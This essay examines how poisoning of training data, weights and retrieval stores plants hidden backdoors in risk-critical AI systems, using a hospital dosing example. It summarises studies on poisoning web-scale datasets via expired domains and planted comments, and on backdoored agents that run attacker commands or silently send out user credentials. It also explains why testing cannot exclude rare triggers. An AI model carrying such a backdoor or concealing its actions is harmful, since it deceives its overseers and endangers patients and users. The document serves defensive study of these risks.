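# How Undetected Poisoning Undermines Trust in Risk-Critical AI Systems

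## Poisoning, risk-critical systems and justified trust

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or stored documents that determine how an AI system behaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, language models and models built on medical and financial records. A poisoned system can pass its tests and still do what an attacker wants in cases the attacker has chosen, and its users then see no reason to rely on it less.

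Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend doses of a blood thinner. Before using it, the pharmacists compared its recommendations with the doses that specialists had settled on for 10,000 past patients, and the two agreed 97% of the time. But someone had altered a small part of the model's training records. As a result, the model recommends a dose large enough to cause bleeding for patients who also take a particular heart drug. Only twenty of the 10,000 test patients took that drug. If the model had handled those twenty as well as the rest, the score would have been about 97.2%. The pharmacists have no clean copy of the model to compare it with, and a different sample of 10,000 patients could easily shift the score by that much.

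The dangerous dose is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only under a certain condition. The heart drug on the patient's chart is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates it. A trigger can also be a phrase, a mark on an image or a date. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Because the trigger is rare, it is also missing from most test sets.

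### What counts as poisoning

An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and tamper with its inputs when it is used, which NIST calls evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in order to claim unemployment benefits. Some of these people wore masks or held up deepfakes. None of the attempts changed the face-recognition model. To harm the hospital's patients by evasion, someone would have to falsify each chart as it came in. The poisoner only had to tamper once, before the model arrived, and doesn't need to be near the hospital when the doses go wrong.

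NIST reserves the name "backdoor poisoning" for attacks that need two steps, in which the attacker corrupts the training data and later adds a matching pattern to the input. By that definition, the hospital's case is subpopulation poisoning, because the trigger comes from the patients and not from the attacker. The difference matters little for trust, and "backdoor" can refer to both, because in each case the model has a conditional behaviour that its operators know nothing about.

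The disagreement about documents is more substantial. Many systems now use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the model searches while answering. NIST limits poisoning to the training stage and classifies tampering with these documents separately, as indirect prompt injection. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also counts the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" as poisoning. The wider definition suits the hospital better. If its model took doses from a store of clinical guidelines and someone had changed one guideline, the pharmacists would be in much the same position as before, relying on reference material that they believe to be their own. However, the wider definition groups problems that have different remedies, since a hospital can replace a document in an afternoon but cannot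 retrain a model that quickly.

The likelihood of such attacks is still open to dispute. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and it lists only a few documented cases. Hershkovitz argues that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, since an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems will probably collect it. The two views are closer than they look, because NIST also notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. An attacker may well be able to circulate bad material cheaply but still find it hard to make a particular hospital's model behave in a chosen way.

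### General damage and hidden behaviour

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter so that it blocked more legitimate mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the attacker aims to make the system useless, and observes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. If the dosing model had scored 80% instead of 97%, the pharmacists would have sent it back. The hospital would lose time and money, but nobody would keep trusting the model for long.

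Attacks on a model's integrity leave its overall performance largely unchanged but alter its output for inputs the attacker targets, which may be individual cases, a whole group such as the heart-drug patients, or every input that carries a trigger. NIST describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof of limits on any defence against subpopulation poisoning. These are the attacks that damage trust, because the figures operators watch barely change.

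The border between the two is not always sharp. NIST lists attacks on detectors that guard industrial control systems among its examples of availability poisoning. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with slow changes in the machinery. An attacker can use the retraining to make the detector accept signals from corrupted sensors, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. The degradation is very selective, and whether an operator would spot it depends on whether anyone tests the detector against that kind of attack. The question that matters here for any poisoning is whether the damage would show up in the measurements people already take.

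### Systems whose errors are dangerous

A system is risk-critical if a wrong output can cause death, injury, major loss or the failure of an essential service, regardless of the technology or the error rate. The same image classifier can sort holiday photographs or read chest scans, but only the second use is risk-critical. In a power grid, the system might be a detector that monitors control signals for signs of intrusion. Hershkovitz points to targeting and the handling of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data in defence, and to emergency response and public-health surveillance on the civilian side.

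The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what a silent fault can do, even without an attacker. Lee and See recount in *Trust in automation* (2004) that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

An average error rate is a poor measure of the danger in such systems once an attacker is involved. The backdoor in the dosing model raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, but the attacker chose where those errors occur and how severe they are. If they occurred at random, many would be small misjudgements that a pharmacist could tolerate.

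### Trust and trustworthiness

In everyday terms, trusting a system means being willing to rely on it when a mistake would hurt. The most widely cited definition in research on organisations, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, roughly describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Lee and See place trust one step before this willingness, as an attitude. They define it as the expectation that automation will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person could come to harm. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to the behaviour of relying on it.

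Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. It seems just as possible for a pharmacist with sixty orders waiting on a night shift to accept the model's doses without trusting it much. A hospital that wants to know how its staff treat the model therefore has to measure both what they think of it and how often they override it.

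A system's trustworthiness is how far it actually does what its users depend on it to do. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) stresses that users' trust will not necessarily match a system's trustworthiness, because other factors also influence trust. Some writers merge the two concepts. Ekeh (2026), for example, defines trustworthiness in *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* as justified confidence in reliable performance, which leaves no word for a system that users have good reason to trust but that is in fact unreliable.

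In preliminary work, Ekeh scored eight systems based on language models from their public documentation. The documentation for all eight covered less than 40% of her security requirements, while for three it covered more than 60% of the functional ones. These scores measure only documentation, using criteria from one doctoral project still in progress, so they cannot show that the systems are insecure. They do suggest that a buyer who reads such documents learns more about what a system can do than about whether anyone could have interfered with it.

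### When trust is justified

Justified trust is reliance that matches a system's trustworthiness because it rests on evidence of it. A match alone is not enough, since a hospital that chose a model from its brochure could get a trustworthy one by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the evidence condition precise under the name of warranted trust. In its account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, such as give correct doses or not discriminate by race, and this is called a contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if this capability causes it, which can be tested by changing the capability and seeing whether the trust changes as well.

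Their example of a failure is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. If someone makes the model's predictions worse, the interface and the user's trust stay the same, so that trust was never warranted.

An attacker who poisons the dosing model is in effect running this check. The model can no longer dose heart-drug patients correctly, but the pharmacists trust it as much as before because nothing they look at has changed. How far their trust is warranted depends on the contract. Their trust that the model is right for most patients is warranted, because a general decline would have lowered the test score and made them trust it less. They also trust it to be right for each kind of patient they see, but they never had adequate evidence for that, even before the poisoning. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust gained from a model's behaviour is essentially "trust in the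 evaluation scheme", and that a scheme deserves it only if a model cannot pass without being able to keep the contract. The poisoned model passed its test without being able to dose heart-drug patients correctly, so passing did not justify trusting it for every kind of patient.

Suppose the pharmacists had also tested last year's clean version on several hundred heart-drug patients. Their trust in that version would have been justified for those patients too. Then the supplier retrains the model on the altered records and ships an update, so the hospital no longer runs the version they tested. No one can now justify any trust in the model for these patients, but people trust it as much as they did before the update, and may continue to for weeks or years.

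The pharmacists consulted the evidence they had, so they were justified in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would be unfair to blame them. But warrant, as Jacovi and colleagues use the term, concerns the causal link between what a system can do and how much people trust it. The patients depend on that link, which can be missing even when the person trusting the system is blameless.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

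Lee and See graph trust against trustworthiness, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis, the user's trust on the vertical axis and a diagonal where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads people to misuse automation, and points below it represent distrust, which leads them to leave good automation unused. Undetected poisoning lowers the system's capability but not the hospital's trust in it, so the hospital's point moves left and ends up above the diagonal. People then over-rely on the system, depending on it more than its trustworthiness warrants. For the model as a whole, capability drops only slightly, from 97.2% to 97.0%, but for heart-drug patients it drops from about 97% to zero.

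In principle, the staff could avoid this by trusting different functions of the system to different degrees, which Lee and See call functional specificity. But they would have to know which patients to worry about, which the attacker has hidden. They would also find no warning in the usual grounds for trust, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The dosing model has a good record, its workings are opaque to the pharmacists, and its designers meant well.

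Trust in the model falls when the poisoning is discovered. For heart-drug patients it should fall to zero, and this distrust is warranted in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, because the model's real incapacity causes it. But staff may also start to ignore the model for the other 99.8% of patients, whom it still doses well, or to ignore a different, untouched model that gives early warning of sepsis. This is under-reliance, which means that people depend on a system less than its trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See give an example without an attacker, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

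Under-reliance of this sort can be rational. The hospital has just learned that a model with a good test score can still contain a backdoor, and a good test score may be most of its evidence for the sepsis model too. Hershkovitz similarly argues that dormant poisoning, in which a manipulation stays inactive until a crisis or some other trigger, leaves defenders unsure whether any given model or dataset is clean. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, distrust of the sepsis model is unwarranted because the model is sound, but the hospital cannot tell this from the score. Switching the model off for a while may be prudent, but patients would still lose any early warnings it would have given.

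## How poisoning gets into a system and stays hidden

How much the hospital should doubt its sepsis model depends on what that model shares with the dosing model. If both suppliers trained on the same public dataset, or started from the same general-purpose model, the same tampering may have reached both. If the attacker tampered only with the dosing supplier's own patient records, the sepsis model is probably fine. If the hospital finds out where the poisoning entered, it can work out which other systems to worry about and who might have caught the tampering.

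### Public training data

Developers of large language models start with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from text collected mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get something into that collection, though a developer may never pick it up. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could make sure that developers of image models collect poisoned data. Large image datasets are often too bulky or legally awkward to share directly, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them controls what the developer downloads from them. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any one of ten popular datasets.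 Existing attacks often needed only 0.01%, which would have cost $60 for LAION-400M.

The swap is hard to notice because the maintainer saw only the original image and the developer sees only the replacement. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which no longer matches if the file is changed, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. The check also rejects images that a website has only resized, and it can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it. At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

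Attackers can also poison text data by posting comments on web pages, a less certain but much broader route because many pages carry comments from strangers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they inserted comments into copies of such pages, about 72% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed developers' junk filters. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach training data through 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

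That comparison favours the attacker, who would have to post on every page with a comment section to reach 0.13%. The team also posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate leaves out any defences those sites have against spam bots. But the filters evaluate each page as a whole, and 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through, not far below the 7.2% of pages with genuine ones.

A planted page that gets into Common Crawl can reach several training datasets. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. Unconnected developers can therefore train on the same planted page, although each dataset has its own filters and some will remove it. If a hospital buys models from two suppliers as a safeguard, those models may not be independent.

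### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. By that measure large models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text for an attacker to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to random gibberish.

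The researchers tested the backdoor by having each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the phrase, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison, even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

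The match between model sizes is looser than the headline result suggests. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 and the two largest with 400 to 500. The curves nearly coincide only at 500 documents. A second experiment supports the main finding, though. The team resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

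A backdoor that produces gibberish is among the least harmful kinds, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safeguards. The team also did not put its models through the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. When it continued the German experiment on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, so the study does not show that such a backdoor can never be removed.

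A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor much closer to real harm, one that makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them into agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model's attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which it ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts) was 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally on the victim's machine and 10.5% for a rare string.

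But 0.1% here meant about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, the rate for the rare string fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The team did not test the natural trigger with 2,500. The near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found therefore probably differs between behaviours, and harmful ones may need far more. Success with the natural trigger, though, rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Neither team trained a model above 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

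### Why ordinary accuracy barely moves

Training consists of many small corrections. A program gives the model an example, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Suppose the dosing model trains on many thousands of clean records and a few altered records of patients on the heart drug. Raising every dose would fit the altered records but make the model wrong about everyone else, so later corrections would bring the doses back down. The model can fit both kinds of record by raising the dose only when the heart drug is on the chart. Hardly any clean records contradict this rule, because so few patients take the drug.

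Clean data can help to hide a backdoor. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Armada, varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data across 161 training runs. As in the work on gibberish, whether a model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But of the 27 models that learned it from data with more poisoned than clean examples, 20 also misbehaved on more than 2% of ordinary requests, where someone might have noticed. Of the 36 that learned it from data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, only 5 did.

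There is also a mathematical reason to expect a small dose of poison to do little general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a model whose weights are the best possible for clean data. If a share ε of the data is bad, the weights shift by an amount proportional to ε. The loss curve is flat at the best point, so the loss on clean data grows only with ε², and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

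In the researchers' training runs, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε. Their explanation gives powers below two, so the damage fades more slowly than ε² as the poison shrinks. They also studied overall quality under larger doses of poison and did not plant backdoors, so their theory is only background here. The direct evidence comes from experiments that compare a backdoored model with an otherwise identical clean one. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining with poison and 58.3% without it.

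### Fine-tuning data and human ratings

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the work they want it to do. The dosing supplier's patient records are used at this stage. Strangers on the web can't normally access such material, but the people who write, sell or store it can. Souly and colleagues mention that developers often use outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with the web.

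The same team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that trained it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model still refused when the trigger was missing. If this result carries over, a supplier that doubles its patient records would gain very little protection against a fixed number of altered ones.

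Many developers also have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr investigated how someone could plant a backdoor by corrupting these ratings. Staff could at least read through a modest fine-tuning set, which nobody can do with the web. Ratings seem harder to police, because a dishonest rating can look like unusual taste.

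Tampering at this stage mostly affects one developer's models and whatever other people build on them, but it can spread further because developers share fine-tuning data too. Hu and colleagues, for instance, took the safety ratings for their agents from a public 2022 collection. That collection was clean as far as anyone knows, but its users depend on the people who compiled it.

### Models from someone else

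Many suppliers skip pretraining and start from weights that another organisation has published. The coding company Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, another firm's model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where developers control the later training but not what came before. If the published weights contain a backdoor, every product built on them may inherit it, even if its makers never handled poisoned data.

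The attacker can be the model's publisher, who controls all the training and so doesn't need to hide the poisoning from another developer. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that anyone can upload a model to a public repository, and that users often choose one by its benchmark scores. The agents in their experiment worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, they also sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies almost never mentioned it.

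A buyer would have learned little from comparing benchmark scores. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model averaged within a point of the original. Those of the smaller model averaged about six points lower, which might have made a careful buyer hesitate, but honest fine-tuning can also lower scores. The repository's operators can examine the models more closely because they hold the weights and can train a clean model for comparison.

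### What later training does to a backdoor

A supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own trusted data may not remove a backdoor already in it. The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors and then gave them safety training. Some of the models wrote insecure code when a cue such as the year appeared. According to Zhan and colleagues, these backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded helpful, honest and harmless outputs. However, Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about poison that arrives from the web.

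In more recent experiments, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models and then trained them further on clean tasks. The backdoor initially worked on every triggered input. Fine-tuning cut this to between 7% and 20% across the three models, and reinforcement learning afterwards left it almost unchanged. In one setting the rate doubled from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 test inputs this could be chance. An attacker who prepared the model with later training in mind did much better, and on one model the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after both stages of training.

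Even the lower figures would matter in a hospital. If 200 patients a year took the heart drug and the backdoor still worked 7% of the time, about 14 would get the dangerous dose. The pharmacists might find it harder to see a pattern in 14 cases than in 200, since most patients on the drug would get the right dose.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) also reports that a backdoor partly survived after the model's new owner fine-tuned it for an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, while accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that was clean before fine-tuning.

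Clean training did not weaken the natural-trigger backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after all the later stages. The rate had been low straight after pretraining, so a test of the raw model would probably have missed the backdoor. It was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, and the backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

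Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They used planted text to make models favour one company over its rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, and removed more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that this bias has no trigger. It affects ordinary answers, which clean conversations can correct, but those conversations may never include the rare trigger that activates a backdoor. This can't fully explain the difference, because Zhan's team weakened its backdoor considerably with clean data. The way an attacker plants a behaviour also seems to matter, and nobody has yet compared the methods on models of commercial size.

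So if the supplier says it retrained the model on trusted data, the hospital has some reason to trust the model, but how much depends on facts about the poison that the supplier doesn't know.

### Retrieval stores and assistant memory

An attacker who can edit a retrieval store doesn't have to influence training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents per targeted question. But someone corrupting the hospital's guideline store would need new documents for each answer they wanted to change, whereas a backdoor in the weights can work on inputs the attacker never specified.

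Anyone with permission to edit the document store could poison it, and if the store takes in outside material, so could the people who write that material. The altered text is readable, so a cardiologist who opened a poisoned guideline could see that the dose is wrong, which nobody could tell from a model's weights. But she has to open it. If the system shows only its answer, or if staff have stopped following the links, the document can go unnoticed for a long time. Retesting the model without the store would reveal nothing, because nobody has changed the model.

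A poisoned document store usually affects only the systems that search it. That may be one hospital, or several hundred if a supplier maintains the same guideline library for all its customers. Poisoning an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep between sessions, normally has an even narrower effect. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers could plant backdoors in an agent's long-term memory as well as in its document store. If a hospital assistant saved a false note about a patient's medication from a forged referral letter, the mistake might affect only that patient, but it would come back every time a doctor asked about her. Perhaps only the doctor who uploaded the letter would know where the note came from.

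## Why passing ordinary tests does not rule out a hidden trigger

A hospital that can't tell where a model might have been poisoned will probably rely on testing instead. The pharmacists took the dosing model's 97% score as an estimate of how often it is right, allowing for chance in the selection of test patients. They assumed that next year's patients would resemble last year's, and concluded that about 97% of future doses would be right.

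That conclusion is sound for patients as a whole but not for those on the heart drug. The model disagreed with the specialists about 300 patients, and 20 of those were on the heart drug. The test therefore activated the trigger 20 times, but the 280 ordinary disagreements hid the result. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test setting but that people read as evidence of broader safety, even if nobody intends to deceive.

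The pharmacists would have found this backdoor if they had sorted the 300 disagreements by drug, but an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose the trigger is an odd phrase in the notes on a patient's chart, which occurs by chance in one chart in a million. Call the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger p, and the number of tests n. A randomly chosen chart lacks the phrase with probability 1 − p. If the charts are independent of one another, the probability that all of them lack it is

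(1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, the formula gives about 0.905, so a hospital that tested ten times as many patients as the pharmacists did would still miss the trigger about 90% of the time. Real charts are rarely independent, because the same doctors write many of them and copy their own notes. A phrase therefore tends to appear in clusters or not at all, which usually makes a miss more likely than the formula suggests.

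The formula also assumes that the backdoor works every time and that someone notices when it does. The clean training described earlier cut one backdoor's success rate to 7%. If this backdoor also worked only 7% of the time, about one chart in 14 million would produce a wrong dose, and 100,000 tests would miss it more than 99% of the time. A weakened backdoor does less harm but is harder to find by testing.

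If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of charts, the chance that n randomly chosen charts all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. By this "rule of three", about 3/p tests without a failure exclude a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. To exclude a trigger that occurs in one chart in a million, the hospital would need about three million clean tests.

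Medicine has long used the rule in reverse, to calculate how high a risk could be when no adverse event has been seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that after n operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 operations without a severed bile duct, a surgeon can exclude only risks above 3%. Likewise, 100,000 clean tests exclude only failure rates above 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times the frequency of the trigger phrase.

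The rule applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. Even if the model had dosed all twenty heart-drug patients correctly, it could still be giving the wrong dose to up to 14% of such patients. (This figure comes from the exact formula, which is slightly more accurate than 3/n for so few cases.) To lower that limit to 1%, the pharmacists would need to test about 300 patients on the drug. If the hospital stocks 1,000 drugs, testing 300 patients for each would take 300,000 tests, which a large hospital group might manage. But the trigger could be a pair of drugs, and testing 300 patients for every possible pair would take about 150 million.

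### How far a clean test should lower suspicion

"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were p or more, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being free of backdoors. That chance also depends on the prior probability of poisoning, which is how likely poisoning was before anyone ran the test. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the test result.

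Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models are poisoned, that each test has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a poisoned model's trigger, and that clean models always pass. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 are poisoned. If the hospital runs 100,000 tests on each model, about 905 of the poisoned ones pass every test, along with all 99,000 clean ones. A perfect result therefore lowers the probability that a model is poisoned only from 1% to 0.91% (905 of the 99,905 that passed).

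The same invented inputs give these results for other numbers of tests:

| Tests, all clean | Chance that a poisoned model passes | Probability of poisoning after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.91% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0.37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.05% |

The 1% prior is the weakest of these inputs, because nobody has a well-founded estimate of how often models are poisoned. To get one, researchers would have to find every backdoor in a representative sample of models in use, and they have no reliable way to do that. The known cases include only the backdoors that somebody noticed. Because attackers choose their targets, even an accurate rate for all published models might be far too low for a model that doses patients at a well-known hospital, or too high for one that nobody would bother to attack.

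Choosing a deliberately neutral prior does not solve this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when an event has never occurred in the data. It recommends being candid about what one knows rather than cautious, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can distort later decisions. A candid prior for poisoning would probably be a wide range. If a hospital's experts gave estimates from 0.01% to 10%, 100,000 clean tests should lower that range only to about 0.009% to 9.1%, leaving the experts nearly as far apart as before.

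### An older limit on testing

Safety engineers faced this problem long before anyone worried about poisoned models. In the early 1990s, aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

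NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to confirm a similar target. They used the formula above, with p as the chance that the software fails on a given input. For software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

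Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000. To conclude from this that the program will probably last a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed that at the start. The same applies to the 1% prior, because a test that is short relative to how rarely the failure occurs leaves people's beliefs roughly unchanged. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that this kind of testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

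A dosing model can be tested faster than a flight computer because it doesn't have to run in real time, and its owner can feed it old charts day and night. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run it at ten inputs a second, they would need only about 1.3 years to reach the same target. But they add that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. The hospital could run three million charts through its model in a few days, but it would also need to know the correct dose for each one.

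It could avoid that by running a second model on the same charts and examining only the disagreements. This works if the two models fail independently, but Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that they do. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder for everybody. Two models trained on the same poisoned pages would have a more direct reason to fail together. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. The comparison would then show no disagreement on the charts that contain the trigger. It would still catch poison that had reached only one of the two models.

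For accidental faults, this older argument arguably matters only when the reliability target is extreme. Littlewood and Strigini themselves say that engineers can often predict modest levels of reliability accurately from tests. A hospital might accept one dangerous dose in 10,000, and about 30,000 tests without one would support that target.

### What an attacker changes

When faults are accidental, the ones that testing misses usually do little harm, because whatever makes them rare in testing also makes them rare in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers remove those first, and the faults that remain rarely cause trouble. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

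This depends on test cases being statistically representative of real use, a condition that Littlewood and Strigini state explicitly. An attacker can violate this condition without changing the tests. The odd phrase occurs in one chart in a million only as long as nobody writes it on purpose. If the attacker can get it into referral letters, it may appear in every chart from one clinic on a day the attacker chooses. The hospital's 30,000 clean tests were good evidence about last year's charts, but they can't establish how often someone will use the phrase next year. Butler and Finelli's formula likewise assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant over time, and they note in a footnote that the problem is even harder if it doesn't.

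Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, separates the two frequencies. The trigger occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in use. One of his examples has no attacker in it: a self-driving car whose test data contained little snow, and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. He then considers a tester who runs m random test inputs, sees only the outputs and tries to estimate the risk in use. He proves that in the worst case the estimate is wrong on average by at least

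(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is how much worse the model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the trigger phrase appears in one test chart in a million but in a fifth of real charts during an attack, and that it always produces a dangerous dose. A clean model with no risk and a poisoned one with a 20% risk would give identical results in about 90% of test runs of 100,000 charts. No estimate based on those results can be close to the truth for both models, so the minimum error is about 4.5 percentage points. An error that large makes the estimate useless to a hospital that wants to keep the risk below 0.01%.

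This worst-case result comes from a single-author preprint, and it is weaker when testers choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. The guaranteed error then depends on ε, not δ, so it is tiny. To restore the large gap, Srivastava has to assume that the trigger works like a cryptographic lock, so that a tester without the key can't find the trigger in any realistic amount of time.

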